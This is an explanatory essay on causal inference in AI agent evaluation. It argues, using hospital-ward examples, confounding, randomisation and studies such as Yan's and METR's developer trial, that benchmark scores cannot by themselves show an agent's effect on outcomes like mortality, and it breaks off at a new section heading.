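# Why Benchmark Scores Cannot Show an AI Agent's Effect on Real-World Outcomes: Hidden Common Causes in Agent Evaluation

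## Benchmark scores, causal effects and confounding

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions or gives advice over several steps. For example, it might search a patient's record, look up a guideline, and revise its suggestion when a new test result arrives. Developers usually compare agents with benchmarks. They give each agent the same fixed set of tasks, score every attempt by the same rules, and report an average. People who must decide whether to use an agent tend to want to know its causal effect, which is how much using it changes an outcome they care about, such as how many patients die. Statisticians and epidemiologists have worked out in some detail what is needed to estimate a causal effect, and a benchmark supplies only part of it.

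### What a benchmark measures

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs its control loop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark in terms of tasks, trials and graders. A task is one test with set inputs and a criterion for success. A trial is one attempt at a task. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run several trials per task. A grader assigns the score and may be a suite of software tests, a human expert or another model.

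SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, works this way. It has 500 tasks, each a problem that someone reported in a popular Python project, and an agent passes a task if its change to the code fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. The score is the fraction of tasks passed. For an agent *a*,

score(a) = Σₓ π(x) · p(a, x)

where x runs over the kinds of task (the different code projects, say), π(x) is the share of the benchmark that each kind takes up, and p(a, x) is the agent's success rate on that kind.

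A benchmark score has an estimand, the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) describes this as the success of one complete configuration (model, harness, tools, stopping rule, budget) on the released mix of tasks, according to one particular grader. Changing any of these can change the score substantially. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark with both human and automatic grading, expert graders ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a grader built on GPT-4o-mini ranked GPT-4o first. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, scores rose by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points when a task counted as solved if any one of four attempts succeeded. Requiring every attempt to succeed lowers the score instead. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed in three in a row only about 42% of the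 time.

Small gaps between scores are also often noise. Huang compared the ten leading SWE-bench Verified submissions pair by pair and could not separate 39 of the 45 pairs under a rule that required a gap of at least two points and an interval that excluded zero. Two of the submissions scored 0.792 and 0.788, a difference of two tasks in 500.

Benchmarks can measure some causal effects, because the evaluator runs a controlled experiment by deciding which agent attempts which task. Zhang (2026) points out in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that running two configurations on the same tasks identifies the average change in task success from swapping one for the other. Huang cautions that leaderboard comparisons do not isolate the effect of the model. These positions are compatible because rival submissions usually differ in harness as well as model, so the measured effect is that of the whole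 configuration.

Anthropic's guide uses the word "outcome" for the final state of the test environment, such as whether a reservation exists in a database after a booking agent has finished. For a hospital, the outcome is what happens to patients after deployment, which the experiment can't measure because there are no patients in the test environment.

### The hospital's estimand

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to give its wards an agent that reads each patient's record and suggests tests, drugs and doses. The doctors decide what to do. The vendor reports that the agent scored high on a benchmark of clinical cases.

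"Does it work?" is too vague a question to answer with data. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives a standard way to make it precise, called an estimand, which compares the outcomes of the same patients under different treatment conditions. The study's planners must specify the treatment and its comparator, the population, the variable to record for each patient, and how to summarize that variable across patients. The hospital might specify these as follows.

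| Element | The hospital's choice |
|---|---|
| Agent | One named release of the model and its harness, frozen for the year |
| Comparator | The same wards working as they do now, without the agent |
| Users | The doctors who prescribe on those wards |
| Patients | All adults admitted to the wards |
| Outcome | Death from any cause within 90 days of admission |
| Period | Admissions over twelve months |
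| Summary | Proportion who die with the agent, minus proportion who die without it |

Changing any row can change the answer. An agent that improves on a ward's current practice may be no better than a rival agent or a printed checklist, and one that helps junior doctors may make no difference to consultants.

The FDA guidance also calls for a decision about how to handle intercurrent events, which are events that happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean. On the wards, these would include a doctor ignoring the agent's advice or the system going down for a night. One option is to count every patient regardless of such events, which gives the effect of *providing* the agent. Another is to estimate what the effect would have been if doctors had always followed its advice. The first seems better suited to a purchasing decision, because the hospital can switch the agent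 on but cannot make doctors follow its advice. A trial that estimated the second could report a large benefit that the hospital would never see.

### Potential outcomes

For each ward, let Y(1) be the 90-day mortality it would have over the year with the agent, and Y(0) the mortality it would have over the same year without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect on one ward is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is

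E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over wards. If the wards admit equal numbers of patients, this is also the average over patients. A negative value means that the agent prevents deaths.

Each ward either has the agent for the year or does not, so nobody can observe the same ward's results both with and without it. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) shows the consequence with an invented family of twenty Greek gods, for whom we know who would die with a heart transplant and who would die without one. Ten would die if all twenty had the transplant, and ten would die if none did. The average effect is therefore zero, although the operation would kill six of them and save six others. The book then shows only one outcome per god, as real data would. Of the 13 who had a transplant, 7 died (54%), and of the 7 who did not, 3 died (43%). These figures make the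 operation look dangerous even though its average effect is zero.

The notation relies on two assumptions that are easy to violate with software. The first is that there is only one version of the treatment. If the vendor updates the model in June, Y(1) no longer refers to one thing, so the hospital's estimand specifies a fixed release. The second is that one ward's outcome does not depend on whether another ward has the agent. Hernán and Robins call a violation of this assumption interference. Doctors who rotate between wards could cause it by bringing habits they learned from the agent to wards that do not have it.

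### Seeing and setting

Suppose some wards choose to adopt the agent, and after a year the hospital sees lower mortality in those wards. This is a fact about the wards that chose the agent, whereas the causal effect concerns what would happen if someone *set* which wards have it. Let A = 1 for a ward that has the agent and A = 0 for one that does not. The hospital has seen E[Y | A = 1] but wants E[Y(1)], also written as E[Y | do(A = 1)].

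Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. In the mazes where the researchers first observed the agents, the type of floor (grass or sand) always indicated which side the reward was on. Both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The researchers then set the reward's position independently of the floor. The second agent still went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was there, but the first did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had learned to follow the floor. Success rates from the original mazes could not have distinguished the two agents.

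On the wards, the part of the floor might fall to staffing. Suppose that well-staffed wards have time to try new software and also have lower mortality anyway, and that nobody records staffing. Suppose also that the agent does harm, raising mortality by one percentage point on every ward. With invented numbers for 100 wards:

| | Wards with agent | Their mortality | Wards without | Their mortality |
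|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 40 | 7% | 10 | 6% |
| Short-staffed | 10 | 11% | 40 | 10% |
| All wards | 50 | 7.8% | 50 | 9.2% |

The hospital sees only the bottom row. Mortality is 1.4 points lower where the agent is in use, and the agent is killing people.

Staffing is a confounder here, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A causal diagram draws it with three nodes, where each arrow means "influences":

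```
          U   (staffing)
         / \
        v   v
        A -> Y
  (agent)    (mortality)
```

Two routes connect A and Y. The arrow A → Y is the effect the hospital wants to know. The route A ← U → Y produces an association between agent and mortality even if the agent does nothing at all. The observed difference mixes the two:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + { E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] }

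The first term on the right is the agent's effect on mortality in the wards that have it, +1 point. The term in braces is the difference in mortality between the two groups of wards if neither had the agent, 6.8 − 9.2 = −2.4 points. The two terms sum to −1.4 points. If the hospital had recorded staffing, it could have compared wards with the same staffing and found the extra point of mortality in each row of the table. When U is unmeasured, the hospital cannot make this comparison, and U is called a hidden common cause, or unobserved confounder.

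The bias can run in either direction. Hernán and Robins give a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves five-year mortality, yet patients who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not, because doctors prescribe it to people at high risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. An agent that doctors consult mainly about their most worrying patients would look harmful for the same reason.

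Hospital records give a real example of confounding. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, used three large intensive-care databases to estimate the effect of mechanical ventilation on deaths in hospital. After they adjusted for age, sex, a standard severity score and physiological signals, ventilation appeared in all three databases to raise mortality among the patients who received it. They regard this as a near-certain sign of unobserved confounding, since clinicians ventilate patients for a reason and would firmly reject the idea that it harms that group overall. For example, physicians can see how hard a patient is struggling to breathe, which the record may not contain. This conclusion rests on clinical knowledge rather than anything in the databases. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which results would be implausible for a new agent,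 so a confounded estimate could easily be mistaken for a real effect.

### Identification and precision

An effect is identified if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, would allow only one value for it. Identification differs from precision, which describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next.

The ward example shows the difference. The true explanation of the bottom row is that the agent raises mortality by one percentage point and better-staffed wards adopted it. Another possible explanation is that the agent lowers mortality by 1.4 points on average and adoption was unrelated to how the wards would have fared with or without it. Both explanations imply mortality of 7.8% with the agent and 9.2% without it, so records from even a million wards could not distinguish them. Without staffing data, or an assumption that rules out one explanation, we cannot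 tell from the records even whether the agent helps or harms.

A larger sample makes the confounded estimate look more certain without correcting it. If patients are treated as independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to −0.6 points with 200 patients per ward, and from about −1.48 to −1.32 with 20,000. Both intervals exclude the true value, +1. Hernán and Robins point out that such intervals reflect only random error, so they increasingly understate the real uncertainty as a study grows.

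The same distinction applies to leaderboards. When Huang finds two agents too close to separate, more tasks or trials may help, though they may not if the agents really are nearly equal. However many tasks are added, the benchmark still measures success rates rather than mortality rates.

### Why randomisation works

Now let the hospital flip a coin for each ward and give the agent to the wards that come up heads. The coin has no connection with staffing, case mix, the enthusiasm of the senior doctor or anything else about the ward, including factors nobody has thought of. In the diagram, the arrow from U to A disappears. A is then independent of both potential outcomes, a condition Hernán and Robins call exchangeability, and the rest takes three lines:

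E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)]

E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(0) | A = 0] = E[Y(0)]

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The first equality in each of the top two lines holds because a ward's observed outcome is Y(1) if it has the agent and Y(0) if it doesn't. The second holds because the coin decides which wards get the agent. So the difference in means equals the average effect. In the example, we would expect a fair coin to put 25 well-staffed and 25 short-staffed wards in each group. Average mortality would then be 9% with the agent and 8% without it, so the hospital would see that the agent raises mortality.

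Randomisation makes the groups alike only in expectation, so a coin can still produce lopsided groups. Hernán and Robins describe an invented trial of 240 people in which treatment seems to cut the risk of death by 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 to 26. But 80 of the 120 treated people turn out to be smokers, against 40 of the 120 untreated, and the treatment makes no difference among either smokers or non-smokers. This kind of imbalance is due to chance, not bias. The confidence interval allows for it in advance, and it tends to shrink as the trial grows. When the wards choose for themselves, the interval does not allow for the resulting confounding, and a larger sample does not tend to shrink it. Analysts can adjust for measured factors in both cases, but only in the trial are the differences in unmeasured factors due to chance alone.

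Even with randomisation, the hospital still has to follow up its patients, keep to one version of the agent and prevent interference between wards. The risk of interference affects whether it should randomise wards, doctors or patients.

Before any such trial, the hospital has only the vendor's score. Yan (2025), in *A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees*, argues that a hidden common cause of agent and metric can leave the effect unidentified unless someone randomises the agent. A more hopeful view is that a score might serve as a surrogate, a quicker measure that stands in for mortality, if someone can establish the link between the two. On either view, the hospital and anyone else judging the vendor's claim must work out what to add to a benchmark score before they can infer anything about Y(1) − Y(0).

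## The argument from hidden common causes, and how far it reaches

Yan is right that a benchmark cannot identify an agent's effect on an outcome such as mortality. He attributes this to hidden common causes. That explanation works well for records of agents already in use but less well for benchmarks, most of which fail simply because they contain no data on the outcome.

### Yan's premises

Yan first posted his paper in March 2025 and last revised it that May. His argument combines a general claim about hidden common causes (section 3.2) with a review of earlier agent evaluations (appendix B).

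The review covers five works. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 13 machine-learning tasks, from improving a model on a standard dataset to recent research problems. SUPER tests whether agents can reproduce results from research repositories. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presents AI Clinician, which suggests doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs. AI Hospital tests language models in simulated medical consultations. Jia and colleagues examine whether language models' decisions fit human norms.

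Put as numbered steps, Yan's argument runs as follows.

1. These works measure how well agents perform.
2. None of them controls unobserved confounders, such as "participants' pre-experiment training or researchers' design biases".
3. Such factors may influence both the agent that someone deploys and its measured performance in the real world.
4. If a hidden factor influences both the agent and the metric, and nobody assigned the agent at random, then no analysis of the data can identify the agent's effect on the metric.
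5. So these benchmarks cannot identify an agent's effect on real-world outcomes such as clinical mortality.

Premise 4 comes from section 3.2, and appendix B takes it for granted.

Yan claims only that hidden factors *may* influence both the agent and its performance. That is enough to deny that an effect is identified if nothing rules those factors out, because whoever claims identification has to exclude them. Plečko and colleagues write that unobserved confounding can rarely be ruled out from the data alone.

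Appendix B gives no example of either common cause. In the hospital, "participants' training" could mean that doctors with more training are more likely to get the agent and also lose fewer patients. "Design biases" is vaguer. It might refer to a team choosing both which agent to install and how to judge its success, or to almost any questionable decision in setting up a study.

### When the agent and its cause always coincide

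Section 3.2 describes an extreme case that Yan calls a hidden identical common cause. He writes it S := E, where S is the agent in use, E is a factor that nobody listed, and the symbol := means that S simply takes its value from E. E also affects the metric. With A for the agent, as in the ward example, and Y for mortality in percent, a simple version is

A := E

Y = 12 + βA + γE + noise

Here β is the agent's effect and γ is the effect of the hidden factor. Because A and E are always equal, the second line becomes

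Y = 12 + (β + γ)A + noise

We can estimate only the sum β + γ from the records, not β or γ separately. If mortality is four points lower in wards with the agent, β could be −4 and γ zero, or β could be +2 and γ −6.

This is worse than the staffing problem described earlier. The hospital could have solved that problem by recording staffing, because ten well-staffed wards did not have the agent and ten short-staffed wards did, which made a fair comparison possible. When A always equals E, no such wards exist, and recording E would only duplicate the agent column in the spreadsheet. This violates the condition statisticians call positivity, which requires that among units with the same value of the confounder, some get the agent and some do not.

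A hospital might plausibly let wards switch the agent on only after their staff have completed a training course. If it intends always to supply the course and the agent together, it may not need to separate their effects and can treat the two as a single intervention. It would still have to ask what determined which wards took the course.

Yan's remedy is to assign the agent at random, so that A and E no longer coincide.

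### Two worlds with the same data

A proof that the effect is not identified needs only two possible worlds that produce the same data but differ in the agent's effect. Suppose half of the hospital's wards have better-trained staff, and only these wards get the agent. Over the year, mortality is 8% on the wards with the agent and 12% on the rest. The hospital can observe only the bold figures below.

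| | World 1: with agent | World 1: without | World 2: with agent | World 2: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-trained wards | **8%** | 12% | **8%** | 6% |
| Other wards | 8% | **12%** | 14% | **12%** |
| Agent's effect on every ward | −4 points | | +2 points | |

In world 1, training does not affect mortality, and the agent prevents four deaths per hundred patients. In world 2, the better-trained wards would have had 6% mortality without the agent, and the agent causes two deaths per hundred patients.

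Any statistical method turns data into an estimate. The data are the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same estimate in both. An estimate of −4 is right in world 1 but off by six points in world 2, while an estimate of −1 is off by three points in each. No estimate can be off by less than three points in both worlds, however many wards or patients the hospital adds. Recording which wards have better-trained staff would not help either, since that information is also the same in both.

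Suppose the agent solved 90% of the clinical cases in the vendor's benchmark. The vendor ran those cases on its own computers, away from any ward, so the score is 90% in both worlds. The same agent, making the same suggestions, can still affect patients differently in the two worlds, because its effect also depends on what doctors do with the suggestions. Perhaps doctors in world 1 weigh the suggestions against their own judgment and catch infections they would have missed, while doctors in world 2 stop making some of their own checks. Scores for a hundred other agents on a thousand other benchmarks would not help the hospital tell which world it is in, as long as every score is the same in both.

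The example is an instance of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, a general result in causal theory. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) conclude from this theorem that data collected without an intervention cannot, by themselves, establish the intervention's effect. They add that such data can still put bounds on the effect.

If every ward had the agent, mortality would be 8% in the better-trained half and could be anything from 0 to 100% in the other half, so overall mortality would be between 4% and 54%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 6% and 56% if no ward had the agent. The agent's average effect on mortality is therefore between −52 and +48 percentage points. Bounds of this kind are always 100 points wide and always include zero, so they can't show on their own whether an agent helps or harms.

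A modest assumption narrows the bounds considerably. Suppose better training does not raise mortality, with or without the agent. Then the better-trained wards would have had mortality of at most 12% without the agent, and the other wards would have had at least 8% with it. The agent could therefore have lowered mortality by at most four points in either group, which is the difference that the hospital observed and that a vendor might present as the agent's benefit.

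Other assumptions can support stronger conclusions, so Yan overstates his case when he says that no existing method can identify the effect without intervening. For example, if earlier records show that the better-trained wards had 12% mortality in the year before the agent arrived, and there is good reason to think that nothing else changed, world 2 looks much less likely. The wards had E without A in that earlier year, so the agent and its cause no longer coincide across the two years.

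The front-door method, from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams, is also an exception among the methods that Yan lists as defeated. Suppose that the agent can affect mortality only by prompting doctors to order a certain blood test sooner, and that training affects mortality but not when doctors order the test. Suppose too that the timing varies on both kinds of ward, for reasons unrelated to mortality. The analyst can estimate the agent's effect on timing by comparing wards with and without the agent, because training does not distort that comparison, and can estimate the effect of timing on mortality by comparing early and late testing among wards of the same kind. Combining the two estimates gives the agent's effect on mortality, even though A equals E on every ward. These assumptions would be hard to believe for a clinical agent, which can influence care in dozens of ways, but they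 show that the impossibility depends on what the analyst is prepared to assume. Yan's claim holds when the analyst has ward records from a single year and makes no such assumptions.

### In a benchmark, the evaluator chooses the agent

Yan's premise that nobody controlled the hidden common causes is doubtful for an ordinary benchmark. When an evaluator runs every agent on every task, no feature of a task can influence which agent attempts it. As Zhang pointed out, the effect on the score of swapping one agent for another is then identified for those tasks. Unlike someone running a clinical trial, the evaluator can also reset a software task and give it to a second agent. The evaluator therefore sees both potential outcomes, apart from variation between runs, which repeated trials can average out.

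Designers' biases don't invalidate a comparison of agents' scores on the benchmark's own tasks. If a developer trains an agent on those tasks, its score rises, but the training is part of the agent, so swapping the agent for a rival still changes the score by the observed amount. The advantage may not carry over to new tasks, however. *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* reports strong evidence that language models have seen benchmark questions in training. In MLAgentBench, the best agent succeeded on 37.5% of attempts on average, but success rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges (public machine-learning competitions). Huang and colleagues note that these challenges may have been created after the underlying model was trained. Earlier exposure is a plausible reason for the gap, though the recent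 challenges may also just be harder.

Confounding affects leaderboards when people use them to compare models rather than complete agents. A skilled team may choose a strong model and also write a better harness for it. The team's skill is then a common cause of the choice of model and the score. An evaluator can fix this by running the models in the same harness.

An evaluator who removed every hidden common cause would still know only the effect on the score, which gives no information about mortality.

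Whether Yan's argument holds therefore depends on what "metric" means. Yan defines it broadly, as whatever measures the stakeholders care about. If the metric is the benchmark score, the evaluator chooses which agent runs, and the hidden common cause cannot affect that choice. If the metric is mortality after deployment, the argument is sound, but it does not apply to the data in MLAgentBench, SUPER and AI Hospital. Premise 3 refers to a deployed agent's performance in the real world, and none of these benchmarks involved deploying an agent.

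The argument applies fully when someone compares scores with outcomes. If an analyst gathers data from 30 hospitals and finds lower mortality in those that bought higher-scoring agents, the finding doesn't establish that higher scores predict lives saved. Wealthier hospitals may buy higher-scoring agents and also employ more nurses per patient. In that case, the pattern would appear even if every agent were useless.

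### AI Clinician used real patients' records

AI Clinician, one of the works on Yan's list, does contain outcomes. It used real patient records, although Yan says that both it and AI Hospital tested clinical agents on synthetic data. Komorowski and colleagues developed the system on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital, taken from the MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later study that used the system, also gives MIMIC-III as the source of its training data.

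The mistake makes Yan's argument look weaker than it is. With synthetic data, the researchers decide what causes treatments and deaths, so they can leave out hidden causes. In real records, doctors chose the doses, for reasons that may not be in the database. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the ones AI Clinician suggested. We would expect this if following the suggestions saved lives, but also if doctors depart from typical doses mainly when a patient is doing badly in a way the system has no data on.

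There is some reason to take the second explanation seriously, because MIMIC-III is one of the three databases in which Plečko and colleagues found that ventilation appeared to harm the patients who received it. Their finding suggests that these records leave out things that doctors act on and that affect survival. It does not show that the AI Clinician result is wrong, since it concerns ventilation and not fluids or blood-pressure drugs. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

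So the hidden common cause is a serious problem for the one work on the list that used patients' outcomes, and a much smaller problem for the others.

### Five faults that people often run together

People who say that a benchmark is "biased" or "doesn't reflect the real world" may mean any of several faults. These faults need different remedies, and randomising the agent fully fixes only one of them.

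| Fault | What goes wrong | Example on the wards | Does randomising the agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Something influences both who gets the agent and the outcome | Only better-trained wards get the agent | Yes |
| Selection bias | The choice of cases distorts the comparison | On agent wards, the analysis counts only patients whose doctors opened its advice | Not if the selection comes afterwards |
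| Poor measurement | The recorded score or outcome is wrong | The records miss deaths after discharge | No |
| Invalid surrogate | A better score does not bring a better outcome | The agent finds diagnoses that doctors would have made anyway | Only if the trial measures deaths |
| Change of population | The effect is different where people apply the result | A teaching hospital runs the trial and a rural hospital buys the agent | No |

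Selection bias can affect a benchmark before it is used to compare agents. Suppose designers want a hard benchmark, so they collect 1,000 tasks and remove the 700 that their current agent solved. That agent will score close to zero on the remaining 300, provided its results vary little from run to run. A rival that solved a different 700 of the original tasks may do well on those 300. The rival would then be better on the benchmark, although the two agents did equally well on the full set.

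Poor measurement can distort both benchmark scores and hospital outcomes. *AgentSuite* lists unclear instructions, wrong results from tools, incorrect expected answers and unfair scoring as faults that make it hard to know whether an agent failed or the test was flawed. Hospital mortality can depend heavily on which deaths are counted. Among the MIMIC-III admissions studied by Komorowski and colleagues, 11.3% ended in death in hospital, but mortality at 90 days was 18.9%. If an agent sped up discharge, some deaths would happen outside the hospital, and a hospital that counted only deaths on its premises would record lower mortality even if no fewer patients died.

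A benchmark score can be accurate and still be an invalid surrogate for mortality. The vendor's agent may identify the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its advice changes nothing if those are the cases that doctors also find easy. It changes nothing in the hard cases either if doctors ignore it there. This failure to change doctors' decisions is the most direct reason that a high benchmark score may not mean fewer deaths.

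Even when a trial correctly estimates an agent's effect, the effect can have the opposite sign in a different population. Suppose the agent lowers mortality by three percentage points on short-staffed wards, where nobody else has time to check the drug chart, and raises it by one point on well-staffed wards, where it mostly distracts people. Its average effect on mortality is then −2.2 points in a hospital with 80% of its patients on short-staffed wards, and +0.2 points in a hospital with 20% on such wards.

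Bellot and colleagues give a more formal example. They describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how each of two treatments turns out in one group of patients, and they construct two causal models that both fit all of those results. They then suppose that the patients also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the same value. With that drug, one treatment does better in the first model, with an average result of 0.8 against 0.2 (higher is better), and the other does better in the second, with 0.8 against 0.4. An observer cannot know which treatment the AI would choose, because either model might be the one it has learned. A hospital faces the same difficulty when it wants to apply a trial result to patients whose other treatments are different, because even complete knowledge of what each treatment does in one setting may not show which is better in another.

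Yan explicitly refers to confounding when he writes of "unobserved confounders" and "hidden common causes". "Researchers' design biases" could include selection bias and poor measurement, because designers choose the tasks and write the graders, but these are not common causes of the agent and the outcome, and his proposed remedy would not remove them. "Participants' training" is a confounder only if it influences who gets the agent. If the agent is assigned at random, training can still be an effect modifier. For example, the agent may help experienced doctors less than new ones, but this difference would not bias the estimate of the average effect.

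Yan's conclusion about benchmarks and mortality depends most on the surrogate being invalid, but his premises do not mention this. His own experiments have the same problem. He could not deploy agents at random and count deaths, so he used their prediction scores on held-out test data to approximate their performance after deployment. The argument in appendix B also omits change of population, except for a hint in the phrase "(conditional) causal effect", which allows that the effect may vary with circumstances.

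The practical risk for the hospital is assuming that fixing one fault has fixed the others. A vendor could respond to Yan by randomising which doctors use the agent and reporting how many test cases they diagnose correctly. This would remove confounding from the comparison, but the hospital would still not know whether fewer patients die when doctors use the agent.

### What benchmarks were built to do

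A defender of benchmarks can reply that Yan faults them for failing at something they never attempted. Huang and colleagues asked whether agents based on language models can carry out machine-learning experiments effectively, and reported success rates on 13 tasks. Their abstract does not discuss what happens to an organisation that adopts such an agent, let alone to patients. The same is true of SUPER, so it is hardly a criticism that neither benchmark can identify an effect on clinical mortality.

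This defence seems largely right, and Yan concedes most of it when he writes that such benchmarks mainly measure performance and are not meant to provide causal understanding. Comparing capabilities is useful because a developer who changes a harness can know within a day whether the agent now solves more tasks, without exposing anyone to a worse version. Yan also argues that randomised trials of every possible agent would cost far too much, so something has to narrow the field before a trial begins.

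There is also evidence that benchmarks are better for comparing agents than for measuring absolute performance. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested whether a small subset of tasks could stand in for a full benchmark, using eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. When the harness changed, predictions of an agent's absolute score became less accurate, but predictions of how agents would rank stayed stable. A buyer should therefore probably trust "this agent did better than that one" more than "this agent solves 90% of cases".

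The defence does not help a vendor who offers a score as evidence that an agent saves lives, because that is a claim about an effect. It also gives less support than it may seem to for a hospital that uses scores only to draw up a shortlist. Agents may rank the same across subsets of a benchmark's tasks but differently by patients' survival, which that research did not examine. A hospital that takes the two highest scorers into a trial is assuming that agents that do better on written cases do not tend to do worse on wards. If the trial shows that neither agent reduces mortality, the hospital still will not know whether one further down the list would have.

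## Finding the common causes in a given evaluation

Yan names two hidden common causes, participants' training and researchers' design biases, but he gives no way to find out which ones affect a particular evaluation. One simple way is to make two lists. The first contains everything that influenced which agent, if any, each person, ward or task got. The second contains everything that influences the result, apart from the agent. A factor on both lists is a common cause, and it is hidden if nobody measured it.

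It is best to write the lists before opening the data, because an analyst who starts from the database tends to think only of the factors it records. The lists also draw on different people's knowledge. Ward managers know why they took or declined the agent, while experienced nurses and doctors know what else affects patients' survival. For the hospital's wards, part of the result might look like this:

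| Factor | Influences which wards have the agent? | Influences mortality? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Yes, because busy wards have no time to set it up | Yes | Bias |
| Keenness of the senior doctor | Yes | Perhaps, if keen doctors also adopt other new practices | Possible bias |
| Age of the ward's computers | Yes, because old ones cannot run it | Probably not | None |
| Outbreaks of flu | No | Yes | Noise, but no systematic bias |
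| Earlier testing that the agent prompts | No, it comes afterwards | Yes | Part of the agent's effect |

The last row shows a common mistake. Only factors that precede the agent belong on the lists. If the agent saves lives by getting doctors to order tests sooner, an analyst who compares only wards with equally early testing will remove that benefit from the estimate.

Nobody can show that the lists are complete. Randomisation helps so much because it shortens the first list to one entry, the coin toss.

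The two lists do not reveal selection bias, which comes from the choice of cases. The analyst should also ask who decided which cases to count, and whether that decision depended on how an agent performed on them or was expected to perform.

### Participants' earlier training

Suppose a company compares 100 employees who use an agent with 100 who do not, and the agent has no effect at all. Trained people succeed at 80% of their tasks and untrained people at 60%, with or without it. The company offered the agent first to people who had taken a course, so 80% of the agent group have training, against 40% of the control group. The two groups' success rates are

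agent group: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

control group: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%

The useless agent appears to add eight points, which is the difference in the share of trained people (0.4) times the effect of training (20 points).

If the company recorded who had training, it can stratify, which means comparing trained people with each other and untrained people with each other. The gap then disappears from both comparisons. But if the record is incomplete, some of the bias remains. Suppose the personnel files list only half of the trained people in each group, because the others learned in earlier jobs. Among those without a recorded course, the agent group has 40 trained people and 20 untrained, and succeeds 73% of the time. The control group has 20 trained and 60 untrained, and succeeds 65% of the time. Averaged over everyone, the agent still appears to add 5.8 percentage points,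 so stratifying has removed only about a quarter of the bias.

The company can reveal this bias by giving both groups some tasks before anyone uses the agent. The future users will already be eight points ahead. This baseline test is a better check than a questionnaire about courses because it also measures skills that people acquired elsewhere.

If the company had assigned the agent at random, about 60% of each group would have had training and both groups would have succeeded about 72% of the time, whether or not anyone recorded training. Training would no longer influence who got the agent, so it could only be an effect modifier. Suppose a better agent raises untrained people's success rate from 60% to 70% and leaves trained people's rate unchanged. A randomised trial in this company would correctly find an average effect of about four percentage points, but the effect would be ten points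 in a company with no trained staff.

This distinction helps with a dispute over a trial of AI coding tools by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks of about two hours each from those projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Across 246 completed tasks, those with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

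The raw averages showed a larger slowdown, of 34%. Before each coin flip, the developers had forecast how long the task would take without AI, and these forecasts averaged 116 minutes for the tasks that ended up in the AI group and 106 minutes for the rest. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Becker and colleagues allowed for it by fitting

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

where T is the time a task took, F is the forecast, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is then exp(β) − 1. Task difficulty belongs on the second list but not the first, so adjusting for it corrected a chance imbalance and made the estimate more precise.

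Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and Willison (2025) suggested that the slowdown might largely reflect the learning curve for such tools. Inexperience cannot have biased this trial the way training biased the company's comparison, because each developer's tasks were randomly assigned to the two conditions. Willison's objection is instead that the tool's effect may depend on experience (effect modification), so people who knew it well might have gained from it.

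The trial offers little support for that idea, though it was too small to rule it out. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, however, a second developer admitted misreporting their experience, which was more than 100 hours. Adding this person's tasks to the over-50-hours group moved its estimated speed-up from 25% to roughly zero, according to a footnote in the revised version. Results for one or two people can't settle the question, and even a careful study can have wrong records of training. Becker and colleagues also point out that heavy users may lose some of their skill at working without AI, which would slow their work without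 the tool and so make it look more helpful.

There is somewhat better evidence that familiarity with the work mattered. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew well, and several said that AI helped most with things they had never done. A company whose staff often work on unfamiliar code therefore had little reason to expect a 19% slowdown, even with the tools of early 2025.

### Developers who would not work without AI

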